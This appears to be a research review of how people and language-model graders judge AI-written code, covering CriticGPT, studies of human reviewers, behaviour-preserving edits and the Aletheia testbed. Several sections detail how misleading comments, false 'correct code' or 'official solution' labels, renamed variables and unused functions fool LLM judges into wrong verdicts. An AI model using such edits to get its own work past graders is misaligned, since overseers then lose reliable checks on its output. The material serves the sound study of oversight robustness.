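OpenAI's public announcement, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), claimed that people with CriticGPT's help "outperform those without help 60% of the time". This figure appears to be the 60.4% from the table, which measures how often raters preferred a critique, not how many bugs people caught.

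CriticGPT also found errors in ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". OpenAI ran it on a large sample of these answers, most of them not about code. Whenever it reported a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without critiques, a second contractor gave "flawless" answers a similarly poor rating 6% of the time.

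The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged. Flagging suspicious answers is useful in itself, but the contractors also saw the critiques, and some may have agreed with complaints they would otherwise have dismissed.

### Preferred critiques and correct ones

Raters comparing critiques had a description of one known bug, so they could check fairly easily whether each critique mentioned it. For every other claim, they had to decide whether the problem was real. Contractors agreed with each other less on such judgments than on whether a critique mentioned the known bug. If a rater mistakes an invented bug for a real one, it counts in the critic's favor.

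An experiment in the paper's appendix avoids this difficulty, but its results were broadly negative. OpenAI collected pairs of solutions to hard programming-contest problems, each with one that passed the tests and one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running any code. Showing them a critique of each solution made no significant difference.

That critic was an early version without the search procedure, so the experiment doesn't establish what the finished CriticGPT could do. But the experiment is the only part of the study that measures whether people reach the right verdict. Its conditions also resemble those that worry oversight researchers, because finding a correct solution took a great many attempts, while the critic wrote one critique per solution and couldn't spot the bugs.

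The comparison could also have used stronger human reviewers. McAleese and colleagues attribute the contractors' results first to their shorter reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge (for example, of particular Python libraries) and to the difficulty of the bugs. They expect some people could outperform the models. An engineer reviewing changes to a familiar codebase would presumably have fewer gaps in their knowledge.

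The critic's training on inserted bugs only partly carried over to natural ones. Without the search procedure, CriticGPT could be less comprehensive on natural bugs than ordinary ChatGPT, partly because it had learned to leave out many types of error that contractors rarely inserted, and partly because ChatGPT had received more training. CriticGPT found more of the natural bugs and made fewer false claims than a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of training.

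The study tested only short, self-contained snippets, not programs that span several files or bugs that spread across many lines. It also didn't test whether ratings made with a critic's help lead to a better generator, which was the project's purpose. McAleese and colleagues warn that a critic with consistent biases could pass them on to the ratings and make training worse.

### People reviewing AI-written code

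Later studies support OpenAI's low estimate of how many bugs unaided reviewers catch. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a planted defect but passed every check the participants could run. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 defects that passed the checks (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they did not fix the defect, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

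Advanced programmers succeeded more often than beginners (57% versus 17%), though each of these groups had only six or seven people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. After participants saw how their first three solutions had done, their success rate on silent defects rose from 28% to 51%, while their confidence hardly changed.

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) tested how well 86 Python programmers could judge assertions, which are statements in code about what should be true when it runs. They judged 74% of correct assertions accurately but only 49% of incorrect ones, for a balanced accuracy of about 62%. They reported similar confidence in both cases.

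Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tested whether people review code more carefully when they are told that an AI system wrote it. They tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners reviewing four Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labeled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool. Each passage carried the label for some participants and not for others, so any difference in how they reviewed it came from the label, not the code.

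Participants looked at labeled passages for longer. The increase was about 15 seconds, or 60%, for a 25-line passage and negligible for very short ones. The length of their eye movements between fixations didn't change. Khojah and colleagues take this to mean that people read no more thoroughly, though it is a rather indirect measure of thoroughness. The researchers had planted faults in the files but didn't measure whether participants found them, so it's unclear whether people caught more bugs in the extra time. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants spent nearly twice as long on tasks where they resolved the silent defect (10.8 minutes against 5.8), but some of that time presumably went into fixing it.

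In everyday work, people seem to review AI-written code less closely than other code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* examined pull requests from 224 organizations, mostly AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI use, and the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with such traces. By June 2026, human comments per line on AI-assisted changes had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level. Comments on other changes had fallen to 46%, so much of the decline isn't specific to AI-written code.

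It is unclear how many more bugs get through as a result. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) reports that developers at one company were 5.3 percentage points more likely to make a bug fix in the week after an AI-assisted change than in the week after other changes. They were also 4.8 points more likely to add a new feature, so they may have just been busier. The study calls the bug-fix result suggestive because it couldn't link fixes to the changes that caused the bugs.

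### Later tests of a person with a critic

The closest later test of OpenAI's claim found no gain on important problems. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) asked 29 developers to review small programs with planted issues. Reviewers started from scratch, from a review by GPT-4, or from a perfect review that the researchers had written and presented as automated. Each condition had 24 reviews.

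The median reviewer found half of the planted issues, whether working alone or starting from GPT-4's review. GPT-4's reviews covered 42% of them on average. Reviewers who started from these reviews kept 89% of GPT-4's points and reported more minor problems, but they concentrated on the lines it had flagged and added barely any planted issues of their own. If they had searched as well as reviewers did alone, and had overlapped with GPT-4 only by chance, the two together would have found roughly 70%. Reviewers also saved no time, even with the perfect review.

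This doesn't refute the OpenAI study, because GPT-4 worked from a one-sentence prompt without training as a critic, and most of the planted issues were matters such as duplicated code, not bugs. Tufano and colleagues also acknowledge that their sample may be too small to detect some effects. But OpenAI's contractors, like the reviewers in Tufano's study, started from a finished critique and seldom added comments.

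A person and a model should be able to find more problems together than alone, because they notice different things. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), Tufano and colleagues compared human reviewers with ChatGPT on 179 pull requests. ChatGPT repeated only 10% of the human reviewers' comments, and about 40% of the additional issues it raised were meaningful. Tufano and colleagues recommend showing the automated review only after the person has finished, to avoid steering the reviewer. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), however, developers at the company WirelessCar generally preferred a tool that presented its review up front over one that waited for questions.

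Research on fact-checking suggests there may be no easy way to present a model's advice. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people relied too much on an AI assistant when it gave its judgment along with its reasoning or confidence. When the assistant showed only search results, its mistakes no longer misled them, but they did no better than people without an assistant.

Field evidence on automated review is mixed. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites an industrial study of 4,335 pull requests in which developers acted on many of the automated comments but complained that some were faulty or irrelevant. Pull requests also took longer to close on average. In October 2026, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) still listed controlled studies of how AI-written pull requests affect reviewers, including their fatigue and tendency to defer to automation, as future work.

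## The same program written differently: renamed variables, comments and unused code

Renaming a variable, adding a comment or inserting a function that nothing calls doesn't change what a program does. Such *behavior-preserving rewrites* also don't change whether the program is correct, so a grader that accepts one version and rejects the other has misjudged one of them. Researchers can find these contradictions without a test suite, and they need labels only to tell which verdict was wrong.

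### Early models of code

Before large language models, researchers who trained neural networks on code had to choose how to represent it. Two common choices were the sequence of *tokens* (names, operators and punctuation marks) and the syntax tree. Both depend on how the program is written, so replacing a `for` loop with an equivalent `while` loop changes both.

In *Estimating Predictive Uncertainty Under Program Data Distribution Shift*, Li, Chen and Yang (2021) trained small networks on Java code from seven open-source projects. One network predicted a method's name from its syntax tree, and another filled in missing code from its context. Training on 2013 versions and testing on 2021 versions lowered accuracy by less than 3% in relative terms. Li and colleagues attributed the small drop to most files staying the same. Testing on a different project lowered accuracy by up to 58%, from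 47.4% to 20.1% for naming methods. Testing on another author's code within the same project lowered it by up to 49%.

*CodeS* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) tested which differences between programs affect accuracy, using networks that identify which of a fixed set of problems a program solves. On 75 Python problems, a network that read tokens was right about 97.5% of ordinary test programs but only 61.0% of programs with unusual tokens. Its accuracy fell by 26 percentage points on programs with unusual syntax trees and by 5 on programs submitted later, but did not change on programs by unfamiliar programmers. Unusual tokens also lowered accuracy the most in two larger collections of programs. In one of these, models pretrained on large amounts of text or code were still right about more than 88% of the programs with unusual tokens, while two simpler networks were right about at most 54%.

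Hu and colleagues put the most unusual programs in the test set, so accuracy would probably drop less in ordinary use. Unusual programs may also be harder to classify for reasons unrelated to their wording. Comparing a program with an edited copy of itself avoids this problem.

### Six edits

Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, tested language models as graders on edited copies of programs. The programs came from CodeNet, a public collection of programming contest submissions. For each of five languages (C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go), they chose 200 problems from contests for beginners, with one correct and one wrong solution per problem. They removed all comments from these 2,000 programs before testing six edits.

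Four of the edits add comments:

- The words "correct code" at the top of the program.
- A sentence saying that an expert wrote the program, usually with a guarantee that it works.
- A sentence saying that a beginner wrote it and that it may be wrong.
- Two or three comments that misdescribe what the code does, using terms from the task. The model o4-mini wrote these.

Another edit replaces the variable names with strings of 24 random letters. The last edit takes a function from a correct solution to a different problem and inserts it into the program, which never calls it.

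The judges were general-purpose models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two sizes of LLaMA 3.1. Each judge read the task and the program, reasoned in writing, and ended with "correct" or "incorrect".

In one of the study's tasks, N people travel through six cities in a row. Each of the five connections between the cities can carry a limited number of people per minute, and the program must compute how long the whole group needs to reach the last city.

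One correct solution finds the connection with the smallest capacity, divides N by that capacity, rounds up, and adds four minutes for the other connections. The judge accepted this solution but rejected it when Moon and colleagues added misleading comments, a comment about a beginner, or an unused function. For the version with misleading comments, the judge repeated the comments' false description of the code in its written reasoning and used it to justify the rejection.

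### Large changes in false accepts, small changes in balanced accuracy

GPT-4o accepted 84.7% of correct Python programs and 36.9% of wrong ones when the programs were unedited. When the words "correct code" were added at the top of each program, it accepted 92.2% of the correct programs and 49.0% of the wrong ones. Its balanced accuracy fell only from 73.9% to 71.6%, because the gain on correct programs offset much of the loss on wrong ones.

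| Edit (GPT-4o, Python) | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 36.9% | 73.9% |
| "Correct code" | 92.2% | 49.0% | 71.6% |
| Expert author | 84.6% | 39.2% | 72.7% |
| Beginner author | 79.6% | 29.0% | 75.3% |
| Misleading description | 60.5% | 17.5% | 71.5% |
| Random variable names | 87.3% | 44.6% | 71.4% |
| Unused function | 77.7% | 32.8% | 72.5% |

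Balanced accuracy stays between 71% and 76% in every row, while the share of wrong programs accepted ranges from 17.5% to 49%. The edits mostly made GPT-4o more lenient or stricter, and had much less effect on its ability to tell correct programs from wrong ones. With 200 programs in each group, one verdict changes a group's rate by half a percentage point, so the small effect of the expert comment may be noise. That small effect is odd, because most versions of the comment also include an endorsement of the code.

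Moon and colleagues found similar effects in all five languages, but the effects varied a good deal between judges. The next table shows how the "correct code" comment affected each judge.

| Judge (Python) | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85% → 92% | 37% → 49% | 74% → 72% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 42% → 54% | 7% → 15% | 67% → 69% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 80% → 88% | 37% → 48% | 72% → 70% |
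| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64% → 83% | 19% → 35% | 72% → 74% |
| LLaMA 3.1 70B | 49% → 83% | 17% → 42% | 66% → 71% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 12% → 46% | 5% → 28% | 53% → 59% |

Balanced accuracy rose for four of the six judges because they had been rejecting many correct programs, and the comment made them accept more programs, both correct and incorrect. Even so, the programs a judge accepts can become less likely to be correct. If 20% of the submitted programs were correct, the share of Claude's accepted programs that were correct would fall from 45% to 37%.

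Misleading descriptions instead made judges reject more programs, both correct and incorrect. GPT-4o's largest drop was in Java, where it accepted 86.5% of the correct programs without the comments and 59.8% with them, a fall of 26.7 points. LLaMA 3.1 70B's acceptance rate fell by 31 points in Go. The judges were told to assess only whether the program did the task, though a human reviewer might also object to comments that misdescribe the code.

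The study concludes that larger models are no more robust. Misleading descriptions changed GPT-4o's accuracy by an average of 20.8 points and GPT-4o-mini's by 16.1. This difference doesn't show that the smaller model is more robust, because GPT-4o-mini accepted so few correct programs to begin with that its accuracy had less room to fall. In Python, the comments lowered its acceptance rate on correct programs by 59% in relative terms, compared with 29% for GPT-4o.

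Moon and colleagues studied the other two edits, renamed variables and unused code, further with Gemini 2.0 Flash on Python. Random one-letter names made Gemini stricter, but names of two or more letters made it more lenient, increasingly so as they got longer. Adding one unused function had no consistent effect across the judges, but with eight unused functions, Gemini accepted 53% of the wrong programs instead of 37%. Both edits also make the program longer, and the study can't fully separate the effect of length from that of the added content.

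These figures are all net changes. If an edit switches ten of a judge's verdicts on incorrect programs from accept to reject and another ten from reject to accept, the judge's accuracy on those programs doesn't change. The judges' verdicts may therefore have changed more often than the tables show.

Short contest programs are also a fairly easy setting for a judge. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) tested eight models on functions from the CoderEval benchmark, some of which depend on other code. The best model, GPT-4-turbo, accepted 72% of the correct Java functions and 50% of the wrong ones. In Python, it accepted 46% of the correct functions and 35% of the wrong ones. Its balanced accuracy there was only about 56%, even though nobody had edited the functions to mislead it.

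### Writing test cases without running them

Moon and colleagues tried a remedy in which Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote at least three test cases from the task description, each with an input and the expected output. The model then worked through the program on these cases in its written reasoning, without running it.

This procedure made the judge less sensitive to misleading descriptions, which now lowered its acceptance of correct Python programs by 3 percentage points instead of 11. It helped less with the "correct code" comment, which still raised the acceptance rate by 8 points for correct programs and 7 points for wrong ones. It also made the judge less accurate on unedited programs. Balanced accuracy fell from 71.6% to about 67%, and the judge accepted 63.8% of correct programs, down from 79.7%.

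Reading the judge's explanation may not reveal that its verdict is wrong. In the examples Moon and colleagues examined, the judge reasoned soundly but still gave the wrong verdict when comments described a wrong program as correct. When variables were renamed, its reasoning was also wrong. Conversely, *Beyond True or False* (2026) found that models looking for security vulnerabilities often support a correct verdict with flawed reasoning.

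### Newer models

The six judges date from 2024 and early 2025, and better ones appeared soon afterward. *CodeJudgeBench* (2025) asked models to pick the better of two answers to a coding task. Claude 3.5 and other models without extended reasoning scored below 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, did clearly better, and even the small Qwen3-8B beat much larger judges that lacked extended reasoning.

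It's less clear whether reasoning models also resist surface edits when they act as judges, because most of the evidence comes from a related task, *output prediction*, in which a model reads a program and an input and predicts what the program returns. Like grading, this requires following the code, but the model doesn't judge whether the code does what someone asked for.

Lam, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CodeCrash*, ran such tests on 17 models without extended reasoning, including all six judges in Moon's study. Misleading comments lowered accuracy by an average of 13.5 points. The three reasoning models also tested were more robust to most edits but used two to three times as many tokens to resolve the contradictions. One of them, QwQ-32B, produced more than 12,000 unnecessary tokens in response to a plausible but false hint.

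Some later reasoning models did better still. In *TREAT* (2025), equivalent rewrites and misleading text lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by an average of 21%, Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 1% and GPT-5's not at all. But misleading comments alone lowered o4-mini's accuracy by 14% and the largest Qwen3 model's by 28%.

Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) got less reassuring results in the most recent of these studies, *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* They took short Python functions from the CRUXEval benchmark and gave the variables common but irrelevant names. Separately, they made structural changes such as swapping operands and adding code that never runs.

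| Accuracy at output prediction | Original | Renamed | Restructured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.2% | 75.8% | 76.4% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 97.2% | 93.9% | 87.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.2% | 98.4% | 95.8% |

GPT-5.2, a flagship model from December 2025, did much worse than a smaller model that OpenAI had released four months earlier. The new names may not explain its drop in accuracy, which also fell to 79.6% when Spiess and colleagues kept the programs and changed the inputs, and to 76.2% when they kept both and only added instructions and an example about types and errors to the prompt. GPT-5.2 seems instead to have done unusually well on the exact published questions, perhaps because its training data included them. The researchers also left all the settings at their defaults, so GPT-5.2 might have done better with more reasoning.

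Names affect reasoning models' accuracy on some tasks. *Evaluating Program Semantics Reasoning with Type Inference in System F* (2025) asked models to work out a program's types, meaning the kinds of data it takes and returns. Rewriting the names reduced accuracy to 64% of its original level for o3 and 62% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the two models least affected.

The weakness therefore seems much smaller in the best reasoning models, but a model that scores high on unedited programs may still have it. None of these output-prediction and type-inference tests includes a comment that calls a wrong program correct, the edit that most increased false accepts in Moon's study. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) audits code judges, but it places the biasing cues in the judge's instructions, not in the program. Venkatkrishna and colleagues include surface edits in one of their test sets for trained graders.

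### Removing what shouldn't matter

The simplest remedy is to strip the comments with a parser before grading, which takes very little compute. This would undo four of the six edits. Moon's unedited programs had no comments, so the first row of the GPT-4o table also shows how that judge would do after stripping. It would still accept 37% of the wrong programs.

Stripping comments also discards accurate ones, which may explain an assumption that the code alone doesn't show, and it leaves misleading text elsewhere in the program. Lam and colleagues put false statements in `print` commands, which a tool can't safely delete because that would change the program's output. The false statements lowered accuracy by 13.3 points, almost exactly as much as misleading comments did.

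*Normalization* goes further and rewrites every program into a standard form, with uniform layout and placeholder names such as `Var_1`. Programs that differ only in layout and variable names become identical, so the grader receives the same input for each. But names help models interpret code. When Lam and colleagues replaced all names with placeholders, accuracy fell by 8.2 points on programs with meaningful names, and by nearly 17 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Accuracy fell by only 2.4 points on a collection where the functions already had generic names.

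One-letter names made Gemini stricter and longer ones made it more lenient, so the choice of placeholder could also shift a grader's verdicts. This matters less if every program is renamed in the same way, because developers can then adjust the acceptance threshold to compensate. Unused code is harder to normalize, because a tool can delete a function that nothing calls but can't always determine whether a particular branch will ever run.

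### Training on rewritten copies

Developers can instead train a model to ignore irrelevant differences. *Contrastive learning* does this by giving the model several versions of the same program and rewarding it for representing them similarly and different programs differently. *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models* (2025) tested ContraBERT, a model trained this way. Renaming variables and functions or reordering statements misled it much less often. However, the task was to identify a program's author, not to judge whether the program worked.

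Too much of this training might make graders worse at catching bugs, because many bugs are small edits too. A model that has learned to treat similar-looking programs as equivalent could miss a `<` that should be `<=`. *VISION* (2025) trains a vulnerability detector on pairs of nearly identical functions, one safe and one vulnerable. The two functions share most of their names and code, so the model has to find the line that makes the difference to classify both correctly. A grader would probably need examples of both edits that change a program's behavior and edits that don't, but its developers could only include the edits they had thought of.

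### Running the program

None of the six edits changes a program's output, so they would not affect a grade based on running it. The test cases that Gemini wrote were of limited use because the model predicted the results without running the code, and the comments could still influence its predictions. Executing the same tests would remove that influence, although some of the expected outputs might be wrong.

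When running every program is impractical, a developer could grade each one in several rewritten forms and run those that get mixed verdicts. Requiring consistency is a much stricter standard than average accuracy. Spiess and colleagues did something similar with inputs instead of rewrites, counting a program as understood only if the model predicted every output correctly. GPT-5.2 predicted the correct output for 79.6% of the new inputs but met this standard for only 56% of the programs. Rewriting won't expose a wrong program that the grader accepts in every form, so the developer would still need to run a sample of the programs with unanimous verdicts.

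## Aletheia: graders trained on weak models' code and tested on stronger models' code

A developer who can't run every new program can run a large number of programs once and train a grader to predict the results. The grader then estimates whether a new program would pass its tests.

### Early scoring models

In *Fault-Aware Neural Code Rankers*, Inala, Wang and colleagues (2022) built such a grader from CodeBERT, which has only 125 million parameters. They sampled 100 programs per task from a generator, ran them on unit tests, and trained the grader to predict the outcome from the task description and the program. They also trained it to predict the kind of failure, such as a crash with a particular error or a number of the wrong size, because they thought knowing why a program might fail would help the grader judge whether it was correct. Graders trained on these finer labels did better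 than those trained only on "correct" and "wrong", especially when the generator was small.

The grader helped most on problems that the generator could sometimes solve. On a validation set of problems that OpenAI's Codex had solved at least once in 100 attempts, a random attempt was correct 26% of the time, and the grader's first choice was correct 39.6% of the time. On a harder test set, the grader raised accuracy only from 3.8% to 4.5%, although Codex had produced at least one correct program for 24.1% of the problems. The grader was better at avoiding programs that crashed than programs that ran but gave wrong answers. On the validation set, it raised the share of chosen programs that ran without an error from 69.7% to 87.0%.

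In an early test of generator shift, Inala and colleagues trained graders on programs from each of four generators of different sizes and tested each grader on all four. Graders usually did best on the generator they had trained on and worst on generators of a very different size. Training on programs from all four gave the best overall results. But larger generators' programs also crashed less often and were correct more often, so the experiment can't show which of these differences hurt the graders.

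Developers still build graders that only output a score. *CodeScaler* (2026) describes one that selects programs about as well as methods based on unit tests, with a tenth of the delay. Venkatkrishna and colleagues argue that superficial edits mislead such graders too easily, and they train graders that reason in writing before they answer. Their testbed, Aletheia, first appeared in January 2026. It separates the effect of a stronger model writing the code from the effect of subtler mistakes.

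### Lists with one correct program

Aletheia uses 4,903 programming contest problems with about 25 tests each. Because bad tests would produce bad labels, Venkatkrishna and colleagues kept only problems whose tests had accepted more than 90% of people's correct submissions and rejected more than 90% of their wrong ones. They then built the data in three steps:

1. Eight open models wrote programs for each problem in Python, C++ and Java. Four of the models are weak, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and four are strong, with 27 to 70 billion. Each strong model has a weak counterpart in the same family (DeepSeek-Coder, Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 or Qwen2.5-Coder).
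2. The researchers ran every program and recorded its *pass rate*, the share of tests it passed.
3. They assembled lists of two to five programs with different pass rates, exactly one of which passed every test.

The grader receives the problem and the list of programs, is told that exactly one is correct, and has to pick it. All the programs in a list come from the same generator, as they would in best-of-n selection, so a grader can't succeed by recognizing code from a stronger generator.

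Lists of each length are equally common in the test sets. A grader that guesses is right half the time on a list of two, a third of the time on a list of three, and so on, for an average of

(1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5) / 4 = 32.08%.

The training set has 50,000 lists of programs, all written by weak generators. Every wrong program in these lists fails more than half its tests. The four test sets use different problems from the training set, and three also change one thing about the programs.

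| Test set | Generators | Tests that wrong programs pass | Lists | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out | Weak | Under 50% | 3,000 | 456 |
| Stronger generators | Strong | Under 50% | 3,000 | 151 |
| Near-correct | Weak | 70% to 90% | 3,000 | 137 |
| Edited | Weak | Under 50% | 18,000 | 456 |

With 25 tests, wrong programs in the near-correct set fail three to seven, while wrong programs in the other sets fail at least 13.

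The edited set consists of the held-out lists with added text that points the grader toward the wrong answer. For instance, a wrong program might be labeled as the contest's official solution, or a correct one might have comments describing an error it doesn't contain. Venkatkrishna and colleagues tested twelve candidate edits on untrained graders and kept the six that most often moved verdicts toward the wrong program. They rejected renaming the variables because it moved nearly as many verdicts toward the correct program as away from it.

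### Training by trial and error

The graders start as reasoning models with 1.5, 7 or 14 billion parameters, which DeepSeek made by training Qwen2.5 models on reasoning written by its much larger model R1. For each list in the training set, the grader writes 16 answers, each containing its reasoning and a choice. An answer earns 1 point if it picks the correct program and 0 if it doesn't, and it loses a point if it breaks the required format. The training algorithm, GRPO, makes the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely. The updated grader then writes new answers for the next lists. After 781 updates on 64 lists each, training has covered the full set of lists about once.

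Nobody tells the grader how to find the correct program or marks its reasoning. It only learns whether the final choice was right.

This procedure is expensive, so the researchers removed three of its parts in turn to see which ones mattered:

- Long reasoning. This version starts from an ordinary Qwen2.5 model, which writes a short analysis before it answers.
- Wrong answers as a training signal. This version learns to imitate its own correct answers and ignores the others.
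- Fresh samples. This version learns from a fixed collection of good and bad answers that other models wrote in advance.

### Longer reasoning, better choices

The 14-billion-parameter grader with the largest reasoning budget picked the correct program in 88.0% of the held-out lists, compared with 63.5% for the version without long reasoning. This comparison is a little unfair because the first grader could write up to 16,384 tokens (word fragments) during training and the second only 4,096. The table therefore includes long-reasoning graders with smaller budgets.

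| 14-billion-parameter grader | Held-out | Stronger generators | Near-correct | Edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 32.1% | 32.1% | 32.1% | 32.1% |
| Short analysis, 4,096 tokens | 63.5% | 55.1% | 44.2% | 54.2% |
| Long reasoning, 4,096 tokens | 73.2% | 65.0% | 54.6% | 58.1% |
| Long reasoning, 8,192 tokens | 78.4% | 69.9% | 61.7% | 65.7% |
| Long reasoning, 16,384 tokens | 88.0% | 83.7% | 66.8% | 83.7% |

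At the same budget of 4,096 tokens, the reasoning model did about 10 points better on each of the first three sets. Quadrupling its budget added another 12 to 19 points. On the edited programs, nearly all the improvement came from the larger budget. So misleading comments still fool a grader that reasons only briefly, but mostly don't fool one with enough tokens to work through the code. The smallest graders gained much less from a larger budget, perhaps because they are worse at using it.

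Part of the 10-point difference may come from the starting model. The reasoning model had already been trained on R1's answers, which probably improved both its knowledge of contest problems and its ability to reason at length.

More reasoning helped least on lists where the wrong programs were nearly correct, and even the best grader chose wrongly in a third of them. That grader's advantage over guessing was 92% as large as on the held-out set when stronger models wrote the programs, but only 62% as large on the lists with nearly correct programs.

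Venkatkrishna and colleagues report that the twelve graders in this comparison (four versions in each of three sizes) lose an average of 5.2 percentage points on code from stronger generators and 14.1 points on near-correct programs.

Aletheia also measured how well the graders could rank whole lists of programs. The grader compared every pair of programs in a list, and the researchers scored the resulting order from −1 (fully reversed) through 0 (uninformative) to 1 (perfect). The best grader scored 0.60 on the held-out lists, 0.60 on the stronger generators' lists and 0.31 on the near-correct ones. The last score is low partly because the task includes ranking a program that passes 75% of its tests above one that passes 72%, which even a careful reader might not be able to do.

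### Which parts of the training mattered

The next table gives each version's average over the four test sets. All versions with long reasoning had the largest budget.

| Training | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full procedure | 44.4% | 65.1% | 80.5% |
| Without long reasoning | 35.4% | 50.1% | 54.3% |
| Without learning from wrong answers | 32.3% | 52.7% | 67.2% |
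| Without fresh samples | 21.1% | 55.9% | 73.9% |

Larger graders benefited more from long reasoning and less from fresh samples. The 21.1% in the bottom row is worse than guessing because the smallest grader often kept writing without reaching a verdict, and gave a readable answer only 43% of the time. Learning from wrong answers added 12 or 13 points at every size, and without it the larger graders' training became unstable.

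On near-correct programs, however, the largest grader's score fell sharply only when long reasoning was removed. It scored 66.8% with the full procedure, 67.6% without fresh samples, 65.2% without learning from wrong answers, and 44.2% without long reasoning. The cheaper training without fresh samples is therefore enough for this kind of program. For the 14-billion-parameter grader, it cost about $7 per training step, compared with $37 for the full procedure.

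Having a trained grader answer several times and taking its most common choice helped only a little. This couldn't make up for any of the components left out of training, so most of the benefit has to come from training.

### Choosing among 16 real attempts

A list with exactly one correct program is artificial, so the researchers also tested their graders on ordinary best-of-n selection. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B wrote 16 programs for each of 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems, and each grader picked one. A random pick was correct 15.6% of the time. A perfect grader would have reached only 26.2%, because most problems had no correct program among the 16.

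The best grader reached 24.8%, or 87% of the possible improvement. The largest grader without long reasoning reached 18.6%, or 28% of the possible improvement. Each result has a margin of error of about 2.5 points, but the 6.2-point difference between them is too large to be noise.

This is good evidence that the graders' skill transfers to a more realistic task. But it doesn't show how well they grade code from stronger models, because Qwen2.5-Coder-7B is one of the weak models whose programs they trained on.

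The researchers also tested graders with 7 billion parameters on RunBugRun, a collection of buggy and corrected versions of contest submissions from CodeNet. The best one picked the correct version in 73.2% of pairs, compared with 80.0% on pairs from Aletheia. Guessing gives 50%.

### Could such a grader supervise a more capable model?

Venkatkrishna and colleagues conclude that their training produces graders that can supervise much larger models, and they hope the method will help people supervise future generations of coding models. The main evidence is that the graders lose little accuracy on stronger models' code. A grader with 14 billion parameters, trained only on weak models' programs, still chose correctly 83.7% of the time on programs written by models with 27 to 70 billion parameters.

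The strong generators may not be more capable than the grader, however. They are instruction-following models from 2023 and 2024 without extended reasoning, while the grader is a later reasoning model. On contest problems, the grader might well write better programs than Gemma 2 27B or Llama 3.1 70B. They aren't far ahead of their weak counterparts either. On BigCodeBench, the strong models score between 5 and 13 points higher. Oversight researchers worry about generators that can do things the grader can't, and a comparison of parameter counts doesn't establish that this was the case here. (When a model judges its own programs, as in the study by Campos and colleagues, the two are at least equally capable.)

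The small loss is also not very typical. At 14 billion parameters, the full procedure with the largest budget lost 4.4 points on stronger generators, but the other versions of that size lost between 6 and 10. The average loss of 5.2 points includes the smallest graders, some of which were barely better than guessing, so their accuracy could not fall much. Excluding the smallest graders raises the average to 6.9 points.

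Venkatkrishna and colleagues repeated the experiment with a 7-billion-parameter grader from another model family, Olmo 3. Its score fell from 86.2% on the held-out lists to 74.1% on the stronger generators' lists. This result supports their conclusions about which parts of the training matter, but it weakens the claim about stronger generators. They had the resources for only one training run per version, so it's hard to say how much of the variation is due to chance.

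The 3,000 lists in the stronger-generator set also come from only 151 problems, about 20 lists per problem. Lists for the same problem are probably similar in difficulty, which would make the reported margins of error (about half a point for the best grader) too small. The held-out set draws on 456 problems, so some of the difference in results between the two sets may come from the problems rather than from the models that wrote the code.

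One small result suggests that unfamiliarity with stronger models' code isn't the main difficulty. When the researchers trained graders with 1.5 billion parameters on a mixture that included strong models' code, most versions did only slightly better on the stronger-model test set. A version that refreshed its samples less often rose from 39.9% to 40.1%. If the graders had been struggling with an unfamiliar style, examples of that style should have helped more, although graders this small may be unable to learn much from them.

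### Better authors, subtler mistakes

The most serious limitation is in how Venkatkrishna and colleagues built the stronger-generator set. They required every wrong program to fail more than half its tests, which kept the comparisons about as easy as in training. This is the right design for isolating the effect of which model wrote the code, but it excludes the strong models' near misses, which may be the mistakes that matter most in practice.

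A pass rate is only a rough guide to how visible a mistake is. A single `<` that should be `<=` can make a program fail nearly every test, while a program that doesn't handle large inputs might fail only three. Some of the "easy" lists may therefore contain bugs that are hard to see. Still, the large drop on near-correct programs shows that pass rates reflect something that affects graders' accuracy.

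Other evidence suggests that a generator's ability greatly affects grading when its mistakes aren't filtered. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning, then had each model judge all the others' answers. They compared the generators on problems that every generator had got wrong at least once. One grader, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematical answers by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Most graders showed the same pattern, though they recognized correct answers well whichever model wrote them.

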